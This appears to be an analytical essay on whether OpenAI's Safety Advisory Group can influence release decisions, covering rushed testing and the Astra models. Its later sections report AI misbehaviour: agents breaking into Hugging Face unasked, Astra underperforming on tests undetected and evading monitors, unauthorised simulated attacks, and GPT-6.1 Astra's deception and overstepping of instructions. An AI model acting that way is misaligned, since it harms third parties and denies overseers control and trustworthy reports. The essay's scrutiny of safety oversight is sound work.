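Altman had promised something much larger two months earlier. A pilot may well need to start small, and OpenAI has real secrets to protect, but neither explains why he made that promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but took much the same view of the promise, noting that OpenAI's announcement didn't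 mention it.

The dispute has since sharpened. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That sounds much narrower than the access OpenAI had announced, which also included monitoring systems and records of internal use. Apollo has a past connection to the October dispute through Balesni, one of its founding members, but its complaint concerns terms it agreed with OpenAI and can describe first-hand.

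OpenAI has partly followed the fired researchers' first recommendation. They had feared that it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, but it has not provided the access that Altman promised. The programme does little for the SAG directly. Transluce will send its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there, but its published terms give the SAG no role. None of the announced terms lets an assessor delay a release.

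### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Former employees know things that outside analysts cannot find in policy documents, but each saw only part of the company. Leike knew how much computing power his team received, and Korbak knew what his job with METR involved. Neither has publicly described watching the SAG make a recommendation and Altman reject it. The most useful witness would be a former member of the SAG, but there is no public list of members, so it is hard to know whom to ask.

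Former employees who speak out are also not a random sample. Someone who thought the SAG did a good job and left for a better offer has little reason to write an open letter about it. Those who speak out have often resigned in protest or been fired, and some later worked for competitors or campaigned for regulation. This is a reason to be careful with their general impressions of OpenAI's culture. It matters less for specific claims that OpenAI could easily have rebutted if they were false, and the company conceded the most damaging one, about the exit agreements.

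The views of current employees are harder to determine. Some are willing to take a public position, since Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Others may be keeping quiet because they are satisfied, afraid, or bound by confidentiality agreements, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Former employees' silence suggests that the SAG is rarely overruled openly. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation on a model, so if Altman had released a model against the group's clear advice, quite a few people could have found out. OpenAI's internal disputes reach the press fairly often, and it would be a little surprising if a story that big had stayed secret through several rounds of angry departures. The silence is much weaker evidence about whether the SAG recommends only what it expects Leadership to accept, because then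 nobody would need to overrule the group and there would be very little to leak.

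## Release decisions under commercial pressure

If Leadership has ever overruled the SAG, or the group has backed down to avoid a conflict, it most likely happened before a launch that OpenAI was in a hurry to make. Reporters and watchdogs have scrutinized several such launches since 2024.

### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had set. Before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

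OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do it and the company was rethinking its approach. This account nearly confirms the Post's timeline, so the case is one of the better-sourced ones.

OpenAI made the SAG's view public in August, when it published GPT-4o's system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The SAG had recommended rating the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. The 2023 rules allowed OpenAI to release a model rated medium, so the SAG's rating did not block the launch.

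The Wall Street Journal later reported that the staff had not had time to double-check their work, and that a second analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. If that is right, the SAG based its advice on rushed evidence, and OpenAI could keep to its launch schedule without overruling the group.

### o3 and the shrinking test period

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week to run safety checks. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The report drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, several of whom blamed competition for the shorter testing time.

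METR, which tested o3 before its release on 16 April, gave a milder account under its own name. It said it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to get better performance from the model.

OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made the process faster without making it worse. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". OpenAI makes the same argument at more length in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which came out the day before o3. It says it can now improve models without as much new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work.

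Automation is a reasonable argument for shorter testing, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, and testing never had to take exactly six months. But automation helps most with dangers that someone has already thought to test for. The GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that no one has thought to test for, which people find by spending time with a model.

According to the system card, the SAG determined that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any category. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI disagreed. As with GPT-4o, the reported pressure affected the evidence the group received.

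The people around the SAG were changing too. OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of the Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down a few weeks before o3 came out and became an intern on a healthcare team, a move he said he was happy with. OpenAI announced neither change at the time. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

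An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had consolidated all of its safety governance under the SAG and spread preparedness work across several teams. The spokesperson named the group's chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years and had held the post for two months. She was said to make "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections a model needs, which suggests that she has real influence within the company.

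### A cautious rating and a disputed clause

The SAG has sometimes been cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution in February 2026, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High for cybersecurity. Under the Framework, the SAG decides these classifications, so both decisions were presumably the group's.

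The High ratings count in the group's favour, because they mean more work and more restrictions on a product. But they are a fairly weak test of its independence. OpenAI launched both models with those ratings, and a reviewer who rates a model High is asking for safeguards rather than a halt to the launch.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber risk but released it without the protections against a misaligned model that its Preparedness Framework requires at that rating. OpenAI replied that the Framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those protections only when a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. The company said it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and that it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53.

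The argument depends on one row of a table in version 2. The column describing the risk of a High cyber model mentions long-range autonomy, but the next column, which lists what OpenAI must do under the Framework, requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" without that condition. A second table, on less mature risks, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High in any tracked category. But it lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading some support.

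The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument. People normally look for a requirement in the column that lists requirements, and OpenAI could have fixed an ambiguity in its own document before the launch instead of explaining it afterwards. It is not publicly known whether the SAG endorsed the narrower reading. If it did, it interpreted the document generously in OpenAI's favour. Otherwise, this may be the closest recorded case to a safeguard being overruled.

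### The Hugging Face incident

Misaligned models inside OpenAI became a practical problem in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what it could do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not applied it to every run in which a model could use tools. Tests run after the incident led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products, which were not switched on for the original test, would have prevented the attack.

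It would be unfair to blame the SAG for this without knowing what it was told. Most of its formal work concerns releases, and this harm came from a model that OpenAI had not released. It is also unclear whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment" under the disputed clause. But a stricter reading of that clause in February would at least have made people at OpenAI think harder about what a model could do inside the company.

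The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team came weeks after the breach. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that OpenAI called this streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI told Constantin that it had strong leaders for each type of risk, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems.

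The two accounts differ less than they appear to, since OpenAI does not seem to dispute who now does what. It had already described the work as spread across several teams in April 2025. Still, Constantin points out that no single team now has a complete view. That leaves the SAG as the obvious place to combine the evidence, and makes it more dependent on a chain of reports that ends with one executive.

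### Astra, the first Critical model

The launch of GPT-6 Astra has been the Framework's hardest test so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. In such a case, Version 2 of the Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

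OpenAI did slow down, at some cost:

- After the Hugging Face incident it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- From 7 August it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring whenever the model used tools.
- It held back its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

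OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September, the company declared Astra Critical and its safeguards good enough for release. It launched Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The Next Web (2026) reported that Sam Altman said the launch had taken longer than he hoped.

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but did not halt it, and work that met the new controls continued throughout August. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it had not confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, only failed to rule it out. That argument fits poorly with its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule out that level. The same caution with Astra would have meant a halt from 7 August, at least until the new standard existed.

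OpenAI could also argue that it met the rule by specifying the new controls quickly, since the text requires a standard but doesn't say how long a pause must last. But outsiders have seen little of that standard. The Framework has an appendix describing High safeguards, but no equivalent for Critical. The closest OpenAI came was publishing two general aims on 1 September. Safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but it would be hard to fail a model against them. When OpenAI published them, the large training run had already resumed four days earlier, and the company had not issued the revised Framework it had expected to have before any model reached this level.

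The rating itself was strict. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts saw the model break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI based its rating on the more worrying result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not explicitly state what the SAG recommended. It says that the internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for the launch. The natural reading is that both thought the safeguards sufficient, although the sentence strictly attributes that conclusion only to leadership. This is probably just loose drafting, but it is the only public statement about the group's advice on the most dangerous model OpenAI had ever released.

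The board's committee could have stopped the launch but evidently did not. None of the four posts that OpenAI published about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentions the committee.

The released version of Astra blocked the most advanced hacking abilities, but OpenAI admitted in the system card that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when told to, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. In tests published on 28 September, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it is hard to say which results better predict its real-world behaviour. Still,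 the institute's findings suggest that the evidence of good behaviour was less solid than the launch documents made it look, and the SAG had to rely on much of the same evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

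The announcement came at a bad time for business, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He was unconvinced by the theory that it was a stunt to make OpenAI's technology look powerful, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The episode is the best evidence against the claim that OpenAI cannot hold back a model it wants to sell.

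The decision is much weaker evidence about the SAG, because the company has not said who made it. Jain explained it to the press, but her reported statements and the coverage by Ray and Jackson do not show whether the SAG recommended it, Altman ordered it or the board's committee stepped in.

The SAG may not have been involved. The Framework lists deception under "Undermining Safeguards", a research category that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, rather than as a tracked category, so the safety team could have stopped the model before any formal review. It is also plausible that the SAG objected, since a successor to a Critical model would presumably need strong safeguards against misalignment, and a tendency to deceive would have been a good reason to object.

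Safety and sales were also not entirely in conflict here. Customers do not want an agent that misleads them about what it has done, and OpenAI already had Astra on the market. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described the choice partly as one about product quality, between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. A harder test would be a model that appealed strongly to customers and worried only the safety reviewers.

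### Why an overruled recommendation would not show

| Model | Time for testing | Published result of the review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About a week | SAG: borderline medium for persuasion, low elsewhere | Released on the planned date |
| o3 | Under a week for some testers | SAG: below High in every category | Released |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not public | High for cybersecurity, as a precaution | Released, with some safeguards disputed |
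| GPT-6 Astra | Under four weeks from first warning to launch | Critical for cybersecurity; SAG's advice on safeguards not spelled out | Released after a delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | None | Withheld |

The published findings for GPT-4o and o3 concern what the models could do. Leadership would be most likely to overrule the SAG on its separate advice about whether to release them. OpenAI writes the system card after the release decision and keeps the full Safeguards Report internal, partly for the good reason that it could help attackers.

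If the SAG had found Astra's safeguards insufficient and Altman had disagreed, OpenAI could have printed the same sentence in the system card. It would still have been accurate, because the internal report would have informed the group's recommendation and Leadership would have determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Readers could not tell such a launch from one that everyone supported.

If the SAG persuades Leadership early enough not to release a model, OpenAI may publish no system card or announcement, and the public may never learn that the model existed. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped it. The public record could therefore omit the group's biggest successes as well as its defeats.

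Rushed testing is easier to detect than rejected advice, because many people take part in testing and some talk to reporters or publish their own results. This may be why the best-documented complaints, about GPT-4o and o3, concern rushed tests. Better documentation does not mean that rushed tests are the bigger problem.
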